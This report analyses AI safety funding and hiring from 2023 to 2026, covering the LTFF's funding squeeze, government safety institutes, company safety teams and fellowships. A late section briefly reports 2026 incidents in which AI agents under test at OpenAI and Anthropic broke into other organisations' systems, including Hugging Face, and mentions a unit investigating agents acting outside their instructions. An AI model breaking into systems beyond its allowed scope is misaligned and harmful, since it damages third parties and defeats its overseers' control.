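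The LTFF raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability in particular, the study of how AI models work internally, because other funders and employers had become interested in it. This was a reasonable way to steer money elsewhere, but many skilled people were moving into the subject at the time. One commenter on Wentworth's post had been stunned by how many of them were at a conference in London.

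### Long queues at the new funders

Several new grantmakers opened in 2023, and they soon had far more applicants than they could support. Lightspeed Grants, run by Lightcone Infrastructure and funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, had $5 million to give. It received about 600 applications for a total of about $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant got the most they could use.

Lightspeed could fund only about 3% of the $150 million requested, which a rejected applicant took to mean that it could fund only about 3% of applications. The requests averaged $250,000, so Lightspeed could have accepted a much larger share of applicants by choosing smaller requests. The total requested also doesn't show how many good projects were turned away. Another commenter's rough model estimated that $2 million to $3 million of it was for high-quality work, but the model's full range, from $25,000 to $25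 million, is too wide to be very informative.

The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several funders with one form, received about 500 applications in its first round. According to Nonlinear, most of these applicants had not applied to the LTFF or similar funders. The amount of money they received is unknown.

Ville and Jona, who surveyed the field's funding in October 2023, listed Manifund's regranting programme, with $2 million, and the Foresight Institute's AI safety fund, with $1 million to $1.2 million. Lightspeed's $5 million brings the total to about $8 million for the year, though not all of it was for AI safety. The LTFF paid out about $3 million less in the 11 months to March 2024 than it would have at its earlier pace, so the new funders nominally more than made up for its decline. But some of their money was not new, since Tallinn had long funded similar work through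 SFF. The money was also not reserved for individuals, and none of these funders had a track record that applicants could use to plan.

One commenter on Wentworth's post blamed the large number of applicants on FTX, whose money and promises had encouraged people to start projects that then needed another funder. Others had come from the technology industry. A former Waymo employee had left after layoffs to study interpretability. Another person had left Amazon because of layoffs, and said that the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 had also made AI safety seem more urgent. These are a few personal accounts, but they suggest that applications would have risen somewhat even if FTX had survived.

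### How far did total funding fall?

McAleese estimated in July 2023 that the main funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Ville and Jona thought some decline was likely but doubted it would be that large. McAleese had assumed $50 million from Open Philanthropy, but they counted about $36 million in its public grants for January to July alone, which suggested about $60 million for the year. Their count left out Open Philanthropy's capacity-building programme, which supported people entering the field, so neither figure measured the funding most relevant to newcomers.

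Later figures mostly support McAleese. In the January 2025 update to his overview, he put Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI safety spending at about $46 million, even less than he had originally assumed. The table compares the main funders. Its totals are rough because the 2022 figure for SFF comes from an older version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, while the 2022 figures for Open Philanthropy and the LTFF come from McAleese's comments on Wentworth's post.

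| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Over $70M | About $46M |
| FTX Future Fund | About $32M | None |
| SFF, including Lightspeed in 2023 | About $7M | About $30M |
| LTFF | About $5M | About $4M |
| Total | About $114M | About $80M |

The total fell by about 30%, almost exactly the amount that FTX had contributed. Among the other three funders, a large increase at SFF made up for a large decrease at Open Philanthropy, though part of that decrease may reflect the timing of multi-year grants. SFF's increase would have done little for people seeking small individual grants, because SFF gave mostly to organisations, and the LTFF's own AI safety spending was never more than a small part of the total. Organisations could use their grants to hire, and advertised jobs increased during 2023.

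### Too little money or too few grantmakers?

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote in September 2023 that all of its teams working on AI were badly short of staff and could not evaluate every plausible grant. She was the only grantmaker there who worked mainly on technical AI safety. That autumn, Open Philanthropy was hiring for more than 20 roles in its work on global catastrophic risks, according to her recruitment post, *New roles on my team*. Her team had not had time to open an application form, so people it didn't know had no regular way to propose a technical project.

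McAleese used grant counts to explain why a lack of grantmaking staff hurts individuals most. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135 averaging $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as much work to check as a large one, a busy grantmaker can move far more money by choosing large ones. A known organisation might then get $1 million more easily than a newcomer could get $10,000.

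Another commenter objected that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar after FTX's collapse because there was less money in total, as a funder short of money would. Zabel's account of the match also suggests that money was short. She said the matching funds would otherwise probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in the same area, so they were not sitting idle for lack of staff.

The evidence suggests that the LTFF was short of money rather than staff in the summer of 2023. Its managers had already evaluated the grants they put on hold and judged them good enough to fund, so more staff would not have helped. Open Philanthropy had far more money but too few staff to give it out in small grants. It could have funded individuals through the LTFF without evaluating each one itself, and McAleese suggested that the LTFF ask for more money. But that summer Open Philanthropy made its support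 depend on how much others gave.

The LTFF's position then improved quickly. On 13 September, Zhang announced that the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and was no longer very short of money for the next six months. But that came to only $550,000 a month, and Ville and Jona cited Zhang's estimate that the fund was still short by $450,000 a month. Both statements can be true if Zhang first meant that the emergency was over, and the later estimate meant that the fund could still make good use of nearly twice as much money.

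By 21 December, donors had filled the LTFF's match. The matched donations and Open Philanthropy's share came to $5.25 million, almost as much as the fund paid out in the 11 months to March 2024. Some of this probably went to rebuilding reserves, and the fund had also approved about $900,000 in grants that it had not paid by then. Still, by early 2024 the fund may no longer have been limited only by money. It relied on part-time managers, and its chair had announced that she would leave by the end of October. Parikh had found it hard to hire fund managers before and had expected replacing her to be hard too. Zhang later joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the LTFF.

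### A lower bar, but no more grant money

By the end of March 2024, the LTFF's funding bar had returned to about its level in early 2023. Zhang and colleagues told donors that projects like those the fund had narrowly rejected the previous autumn would now narrowly pass. Applicants who had just missed the bar in September therefore had a better chance if they could wait six months. The bar was still higher than before FTX's collapse, and Zhang expected it to keep changing as donations rose and fell.

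After the LTFF lowered its bar, its grants did not return to their earlier volume. In a comment on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimated that the fund granted $5.4 million in 2024, of which $4 million was for AI safety. The total works out to $450,000 a month, slightly less than during the squeeze. Fewer strong applicants may have come forward, or the fund may still have been short of managers. McAleese also estimated that Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending rose from about $46 million in 2023 to $63.6 million in 2024. The recovery began with Open Philanthropy, which mainly supported organisations, while LTFF funding for individuals and small groups stayed at about its 2023 level.

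## Government AI safety institutes as employers, 2023 to 2026

As grants to individuals became scarcer in 2023, governments began hiring people to test advanced AI models. These jobs could have made up for some of the lost grants. On the job board of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, government postings briefly outnumbered nonprofit ones in early 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*.

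### Britain builds an institute

The UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. That November, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), housed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity". UK AISI tests leading models, often before their release, and tells ministers what risks it finds.

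The UK AI Safety Institute's technical team grew quickly from a small base. *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) noted that the research team had tripled its capacity. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and had promised to reach 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. The team had more than 30 members in May, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. That month, a committee of MPs praised the recruitment and urged the next government to preserve the institute's freedom to hire, Research Professional News reported.

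Many more officials worked on AI policy than on testing models. Bhatti (2024) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that UK AISI and DSIT's AI policy directorate together had roughly 200 officials. The 23 researchers were just over a tenth of them. The others included teams on regulation, strategy and international relations, where a newcomer would need policy skills more than research experience.

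In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament's science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute still lists work on alignment and control, which most AI safety newcomers train for. Alignment is about whether AI systems behave as intended, and control is about overseeing systems that may not.

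| Date | Money or staff at the UK institute |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100M announced for the taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |
| 2025/26 | £66M budget, more than 100 technical staff |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60M a year, as planned in October 2025 |
| October 2026 | £120M more, with no period stated |

### A flat budget, then £120 million more

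By 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, over four times as many as in February 2024 (DSIT, 2026), but its rapid growth was due to end that year. DSIT planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million, a 9% cut before inflation, and hold it there until 2030 to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The plan left no money for a larger team, so most openings after 2025 would have come from people leaving.

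The plan changed within a year. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum in the Budget. If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, it adds £40 million a year and raises the annual budget to £100 million.

The institute's current budget comes to at most £660,000 per member of technical staff, which also has to cover policy staff and other running costs. At the same ratio, £40 million a year would support about 60 more technical posts. Neither announcement mentions posts, and the number could be much lower if the institute spends the money mainly on testing equipment or outside contracts.

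The Budget also funded new public bodies that will need similar staff, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and a £40 million unit that will investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The one most explicitly aimed at beginners is a centre in Manchester that will train government cyber and AI experts, but it belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre, and its graduates may do ordinary cybersecurity work.

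### Experienced staff, but not always in AI safety

UK AISI recruited its leaders from senior positions elsewhere. Its chief technology officer had led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute says its technical staff have experience at leading industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. In its annual report, DSIT also describes a new sourcing function that brings leading AI talent into government. These accounts do not suggest that the institute relies on recent graduates.

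An experienced professional can still be new to AI safety. A post that accepts an engineer who has spent five years building software at a bank, and has never worked in the field, is an entry-level opening. UK AISI needed many people with software engineering skills. Of its 215 postings on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026, 71 (33%) were tagged for software engineering, 117 (54%) for research and 84 (39%) for policy. Some had more than one tag, including 45 tagged for both research and software engineering.

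These tags describe skills, not years of experience, so any count of the posts a newcomer could have got is a guess. In the June 2026 snapshot of eight safety organisations, 6% of open roles were within reach of early-career applicants. At that share, about 13 of the 215 postings would have suited them, and if the share were a quarter, about 54 would have. The lower figure may be too low for the earlier years, since 80,000 Hours found that posts asking for one to four years' experience were among the most common on its board and had grown quickly. However, that finding covers all sectors together, and the same data showed few posts for people with no experience.

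Software engineers changing career had a better chance at UK AISI than graduates who had only completed a short research project. These graduates had relied more on LTFF grants, and their research experience did not help them meet the citizenship and clearance rules for some government posts.

### One employer with more than half the public postings

Public institutions placed 386 (11%) of the 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the board over those three years. UK AISI placed 215 of the 386, or 56%. That was about half as many as the 440 that 53 nonprofits placed together.

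The concentration was greatest in technical work. All the other public institutions on the board placed 171 postings, and only 20 of those had a software engineering tag, compared with 71 at UK AISI. Their postings were mostly about policy:

| Skill tag | UK AISI, 215 postings | Other public institutions, 171 postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 117 (54%) | 69 (40%) |
| Policy | 84 (39%) | 128 (75%) |
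| Software engineering | 71 (33%) | 20 (12%) |
| Research and software engineering | 45 (21%) | 15 (9%) |

An applicant who could not work for the British government had few technical public-sector posts to choose from. The rest of the public sector advertised 20 software engineering roles in three years, or about one every two months. Most public-sector postings were in Britain or the United States, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union. UK AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, which may have helped some candidates who could not move to London, but an office abroad does not by itself remove a citizenship or clearance requirement.

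The figures may exaggerate Britain's share. 80,000 Hours says it may miss good jobs in sectors it knows less well, and a British institute with close links to the AI safety field is easier for it to find than a team inside a foreign ministry. A posting may also cover several hires, or an employer may advertise the same job twice. But the gap in technical work is too large for a modest number of missing posts to close.

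Because so many of the posts are at one institute, a UK Treasury decision can affect public-sector openings for the whole field. The flat budget planned in 2025 would have slowed hiring at the institute, which had advertised more than half of the public-sector jobs. Applicants elsewhere would have had no comparable alternative, because the American and European bodies were smaller or hired slowly.

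### The American institute stays small

The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute under President Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Like UK AISI, it tests frontier models, but it has much less money.

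FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years. It also reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If the staff ratio also holds for technical staff, CAISI has around 30 technical staff.

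Flat funding leaves little room to add junior posts, particularly when experienced testers are expensive. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in 2026 that such people could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to be able to attract highly talented people for "tours of duty", or temporary periods in government before they return to other work. That approach might suit a company engineer taking a break from an established career, but not someone who needs a first job.

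The federal staff cuts of early 2025 made government work look less secure. In February, as the Trump administration began looking for federal roles to cut, 80,000 Hours saw more searches for jobs in Washington. Some of those searching may have been federal employees seeking new work, in which case newcomers faced more experienced competitors. The institute's appropriation stayed at $10 million, but the cuts could still have discouraged applicants or led staff to leave.

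CAISI's leadership also changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised he used to work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Burns's removal gave anyone coming from an AI company reason to wonder whether a former employer would count against them, and CAISI depends on such people to train its junior staff.

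Congress may give CAISI more money and permanent legal status. A House bill would establish it in law and authorize $20 million a year, twice its recent appropriation. An expert quoted by Transformer expected that amount to let CAISI do slightly more of what it already does. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needed. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a February 2026 Senate proposal that would widen the government's power to hire technical AI experts and provide for an audit of its use of temporary fellows. Permanent legal status might help CAISI recruit as much as the money would, since candidates would have less reason to fear that the next administration would close it.

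### The EU AI Office and its 36, 37 or 38 officials

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act. In August 2026 it gained powers to investigate and fine the developers of the most capable models. The office has about 145 staff, roughly 35 of whom supervise these models, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS.

Other counts of the specialist team are close to that. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and the Croatian tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, gives 37 officials in a unit called A3. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes "an additional 38 people" joining the office, but AP was probably counting the same team. tportal reports that the unit had spent two years preparing for enforcement, so the 38 are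 unlikely to be new openings that summer.

The office has found it hard to fill posts. Dagens PS blames rigid EU pay scales, which cannot match what AI companies offer, and reports that the work will probably need more than 150 people. tportal reports that the unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025. Low pay might make an employer more willing to hire beginners, because experienced candidates turn down the jobs. But the unit has only about 35 people and long lacked a permanent head, so it has few staff who can train beginners. Its inspectors also have to challenge the safety claims of companies with far larger teams.

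Reaching 150 posts would mean adding about 115, more than the number of technical staff UK AISI added between February 2024 and 2026. The 150 figure is an estimate of what enforcement requires, and the EU has not committed money for the additional posts.

### Grants to teams outside government

UK AISI also pays people it does not employ. Clark (2024) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's Systemic Safety Grants offered up to £200,000 to projects on the risks of AI. A later Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, enough for at least 25 projects, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. UK AISI now says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants. That wording could include money from partners, and the total may include the earlier programmes.

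A £200,000 grant could employ a junior researcher on a £40,000 salary for about two and a half years, at £80,000 a year under McAleese's rule that an employee costs about twice their salary. If each of 25 projects hired one beginner, the Challenge Fund would create 25 openings, nearly twice the lower estimate of 13 for UK AISI's own postings.

That number depends on choices made outside the institute. A project leader could instead spend the grant on computing, an experienced colleague, or keeping an assistant whose contract is about to end. Those uses may be better for the research, but they do not create an entry-level opening. Compared with the LTFF's grants, these also put an established team between the funder and the newcomer. This can help a beginner, who gets a supervisor as well as a salary, but only after someone else has won the grant and decided to recruit.

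### Did public money replace the lost grants?

The main philanthropic funders spent about $34 million less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million, more than three times the size of that drop, though it did not have to spend it all in one year.

Government hiring made up for much less of the loss among newcomers. In the 11 months to March 2024, the LTFF made between 30 and 56 fewer AI safety grants than it would have at its earlier pace. The British taskforce and institute had hired 23 technical researchers by February 2024. Even if all of them were new to AI safety, newcomers would have filled fewer posts than there were missing grants. The two are closer when measured in working time. At 6 to 12 months each, the missing grants would have supported between 15 and 56 years of work, compared with 23 years for every year the researchers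 stayed. This comparison still counts all 23 as newcomers, which is very unlikely given the institute's account of its staff.

When a government institute hires an experienced researcher from a university or nonprofit, the old employer may promote someone to fill the gap and recruit a beginner below them. It may also lose the only person who had time to supervise a beginner. Supervisors were already scarce, so in small organisations this loss could easily have outweighed the new junior openings. A big company could replace a departing researcher more easily.

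UK AISI probably offset part of the loss for software engineers and policy specialists moving into AI safety, but little of it for people who wanted money to try research for a few months. The evidence is stronger for the second group, because a salaried government job was not a close substitute for the grant they had lost. The estimate for engineers is based mainly on the 71 software engineering postings, and it would be lower if most of those jobs went to people who already worked on AI safety at a company or nonprofit.

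## Safety teams at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies pay their safety staff from investment and sales, so the loss of FTX's donations did not reduce their hiring budgets. They also had far more money than the field's donors. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, according to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. That was about 125 times what the main philanthropic funders spent on AI safety that year. Even Conjecture, an AI safety start-up with 21 staff, had raised $25 million, four or five times what the LTFF gave away in a year.

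Safety teams needed very little of this money. McAleese estimated that four companies together spent about $32 million a year on them in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million). His highest estimate for OpenAI, $20 million, was 0.2% of Microsoft's investment. A fast-growing company could therefore expand its safety team without finding another funder. It also had business reasons to do so, since safety staff help prevent customers from misusing its products.

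Company hiring held up while grants to individuals were scarce. 80,000 Hours briefly posted more AI jobs at companies than at nonprofits in early 2024. The LTFF was still rejecting about four in five applications at the time.

### Team sizes in 2023 and since

McAleese's figures for 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but they give a starting point. The team sizes and costs are estimates.

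| Company | All staff | Safety team | Share of staff | Yearly cost per safety employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | 0.3–1.2% | $400,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | 0.4–1.6% | $600,000 |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | 6–24% | $600,000 |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | 24–71% | $300,000 |

Together the four teams had between 25 and 95 people. At $600,000 a year, one safety employee cost as much as 16 average LTFF grants, so company money created far fewer openings per dollar than grant money.

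The range for Google DeepMind was probably too low. By August 2024 the company had 30 to 50 people, depending on which staff it counted, working on frontier safety and on the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. These teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point. Those rates imply 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and 22 to 36 at the end. McAleese may have been counting a narrower group.

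Safety staff at Google have since become harder to count. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their AGI safety team once did most of the work on severe risks, which now involves many teams across Google. DeepMind also has an AI responsibility unit of about 90 people, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The unit's work includes testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Adding it to the 2024 figure of 30–50 for the AGI teams would give a total of 120–140.

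Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on safety across AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries 200 to 400 passengers, so this implies a few hundred people, several times McAleese's total for four companies in 2023. The two estimates may not cover the same companies or jobs. Olson was also arguing that companies spend too little on safety, and a low number supported that argument.

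### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, while the LTFF was running out of money. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. The promise was for computing power rather than salaries, so it was a poor guide to how many people the team would hire.

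In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for university laboratories, nonprofits, graduate students and individual researchers. Two months earlier the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had announced $10 million, mainly for new ways to test models. Together the two funds were worth more than half of the $34 million drop in philanthropic spending that year. But they came too late for people the LTFF had turned away that summer, and it is unclear how much of the money reached newcomers.

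OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining researchers to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic. OpenAI was not short of money at the time. The number of safety posts at a company depends not only on income but also on managers' priorities and whether senior researchers want to stay.

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours reported in March 2025 that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The timing fits the end of Superalignment, but the cause is uncertain. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could help reduce major risks from AI, so the number of OpenAI postings could have fallen because its staff came to think less of those jobs, even if OpenAI was hiring as before.

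### Anthropic grows fastest

Anthropic had 164 staff in McAleese's table. By March 2026 it had placed more safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours board than any other AI company. The investment that paid for this growth also made Anthropic employees' shares valuable, and by 2026 those shares were a source of donations to AI safety.

Anthropic also kept its staff better than its rivals did. According to data from the analytics firm Zeki, published by Fortune (2026), Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio in the same data fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

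These ratios cover much more than safety, and they are a poor guide to the number of vacancies. A company that loses many people may advertise many jobs just to replace them. Some people also move between employers in the same field. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic, for example, filled a post without bringing anyone new into AI safety. Such a move helps a newcomer only if the old employer hires one as a replacement.

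### Why more safety posts need not mean more junior research posts

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 645 AI safety and security postings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, 18% of all such postings on the board. Anthropic had 253 of the 645. The Google count includes relevant jobs outside DeepMind.

| Skill tag | All six companies, 645 postings | Anthropic, 253 postings |
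|---|---|---|
| Information security | 314 (48.7%) | 45.5% |
| Software engineering | 253 (39.2%) | 41.5% |
| Research | 239 (37.1%) | 39.1% |

Information security staff protect a company's computers, data and models from theft and attack. This matters for safety because someone who steals a powerful model can use it without the developer's safeguards. But information security is a separate profession from AI safety research, and only 52 of the 314 security postings also had a research tag. A company could therefore double its security team without creating any jobs for people who had just finished a research fellowship.

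The research postings often required engineering skill too. A software engineering tag appeared on 111 of the 239. The other 128 amount to about 43 a year across all six companies, and even those may have called for some programming, because the tags record only a job's most important skills. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) tell applicants to DeepMind's AGI safety team that researchers there must be fairly skilled engineers.

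The six companies still advertised slightly more research posts than the 53 nonprofits in the same data, 239 compared with 205. A rise in company hiring could therefore help junior researchers, but the job board data on companies show skills, not seniority. The count is also uncertain because some companies now advertise safety work as evaluations, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), preparedness or compliance, which a search for "AI safety" jobs can miss.

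Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) is an example of what a company may mean by an accessible post. Applicants for the London job needed a relevant degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and experience of working with research teams. Google preferred applicants who had worked on AI safety but did not require it, so an engineer with three years at a bank could apply if they had also worked with a research team. Someone straight from university would not have qualified. Under 80,000 Hours' definitions, the post was junior (one to four years' experience) rather than entry-level.

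### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Companies have made more room for newcomers through fellowships. Anthropic planned 10 to 15 places for its pilot fellowship, which ran for six months from March 2025. It designed the pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals moving into AI safety, though anyone could apply. Fellows worked full-time with Anthropic's researchers but were not its employees.

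The programme grew quickly, and Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, nearly as many as the 239 research postings that all six companies placed on the board in three years. This comparison overstates the fellowship's size because fellows now stay for only four months. At that length, 200 places come to about 67 years of work.

Anthropic fellows receive $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, plus benefits, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. A US fellow earns about $65,000 over four months, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. The LTFF's median AI safety grant of $25,000 would cover six and a half weeks of this stipend. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing, which brings the cost of a place to about $125,000, excluding mentors' time and office space. At that cost, 200 places would total about $25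 million.

Applicants do not need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, told its students that the main technical requirement was strong Python programming. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose. In one project, fellows found that a model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, to another model through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Fellows mostly use openly available models and public access to commercial ones, so Anthropic can take on outsiders without giving them access to its internal systems.

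More than 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. That is at least 35 people if 100 of the 200 fellows had finished in time to be counted, and about 70 if nearly all had. Even 35 is close to the top of McAleese's estimate for Anthropic's whole safety team in 2023. The fellowship probably also replaces some ordinary junior hiring, since mentors already know how the fellows work.

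Anthropic earlier reported stronger results for the programme's first cohort, with more than 80% of fellows producing papers and more than 40% joining the company. The publication rate for the whole programme is now just over 65%. Anthropic may have less room to hire fellows as the programme grows, but recent fellows have also had less time to publish or find a job.

Some of the places are outside safety research. USC Viterbi lists five tracks, including one on the performance of machine learning systems, one on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and one on economics and policy. If Anthropic's total includes these three, it overstates the number of openings in AI safety.

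### OpenAI's fellowship and DeepMind's mentors

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar programme in April 2026. Its Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker report on the end of two OpenAI safety teams, Superalignment and AGI readiness. Temporary fellowships do not replace the staff posts in those teams, but newcomers had a better chance of getting a fellowship than a staff post.

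| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Nearly five months |
| Places | More than 200 since early 2025 | Not announced |
| Pay in the United States | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Later hiring | More than 35% joined Anthropic | First cohort still under way |

The amounts for OpenAI come from a news summary, Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. OpenAI's own announcement mentions a monthly stipend and computing support but gives no figures. At $3,850 a week, a fellow would receive about $80,000 in total. OpenAI closed applications on 3 May and promised decisions by 25 July, so some applicants could wait 12 weeks for an answer and, if accepted, another seven to start. Neither company's announcement gives the number of applications,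 so the acceptance rates are unknown.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team helps newcomers mainly by mentoring researchers outside the company, partly through MATS. In the year to February 2025, about ten of its members supervised around 50 outside researchers, at least as many people as the whole team had a few months earlier (30 to 50). Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of outside work that the team advised on over two years. They say many of the people it advised now work full-time on safety, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI and elsewhere. When philanthropy pays these researchers' stipends, a cut in grants could remove openings even while the company is growing.

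### Getting a staff job at DeepMind

The team's permanent posts are harder to get. Farquhar and Shah describe a process that usually takes at least a couple of months:

1. Applicants send a CV and, ideally, a short note on why they fit the team and want to join it. A member of staff reads the note.
2. Those who pass have a short screening interview.
3. A fairly small number go on to about four remote interviews. In the engineering interviews they may use AI coding agents, and the team expects most people who choose not to use them to fail.
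4. A very small number meet individual teams to find a match.

Someone with no background in AI safety can pass the first stage, but has to explain why they want to move into the field. The team also expects engineers to work well with AI tools, which may favour people with enough experience to spot the tools' mistakes. Google offered $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus shares for the American version of the post.

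In early 2025 this team's leaders described people as by far their scarcest resource, so money was not what kept the team small. They also warned that if the team grew by more than about a quarter in a short time, further hires could do more harm than good. A team of 40 would reach that limit after ten hires, some of whom would probably be experienced researchers.

### Redeployment after the 2026 agent incidents

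In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents gave companies a strong reason to assign more people to security and agent control. This would create openings for outside applicants only if companies recruited rather than moving existing staff.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so none of those places was open to outside applicants. That was more than the roughly 115 Anthropic postings tagged information security on the 80,000 Hours board in the three years to March 2026. Interviewees had already told MATS Research that companies tended to fill practical safety posts with their own engineers.

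Anthropic may need fewer outside security engineers now that it has moved so many of its own engineers into security. It may also recruit to fill the gaps in its product teams, but those would not be AI safety jobs. Engineers who are new to security need guidance from experienced colleagues, which leaves those colleagues less time to train beginners.

Google also moved safety staff in August, putting DeepMind's AI responsibility unit under the department that runs lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks reports that employees feared losing some of their independence and visibility into how Google builds its Gemini models. The move added no jobs, though some vacancies could open if unhappy staff leave.

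The clearest example of external hiring that summer was at DeepMind's AGI safety team, which wanted researchers and engineers. One of Google's priorities for the new posts was controlling AI agents. Google probably planned the hiring before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It published the London advert on 23 July, within two weeks of the attack, and companies usually need longer than that to approve a new post.

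Anthropic was also still recruiting fellows in early October, with an 18 October deadline for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The fellowship's security track does not appear to be a response to the incidents, because *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) already described security as part of the programme in June.

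## The return of grant money and the growth of training fellowships, 2024 to 2025

Philanthropic funding for AI safety barely grew in 2024, then rose several-fold in 2025. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants rose by about $18 million in 2024, to $63.6 million, but SFF's fell by almost as much, to $13.2 million, and the LTFF's barely changed. Together the three gave about $80 million, the same as in 2023.

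Manifund counts 232 grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2025, totaling $409 million. That is more than six times McAleese's figure for 2024, but the two counts cover different grants, so the difference may not reflect a rise in funding.

### A like-for-like comparison

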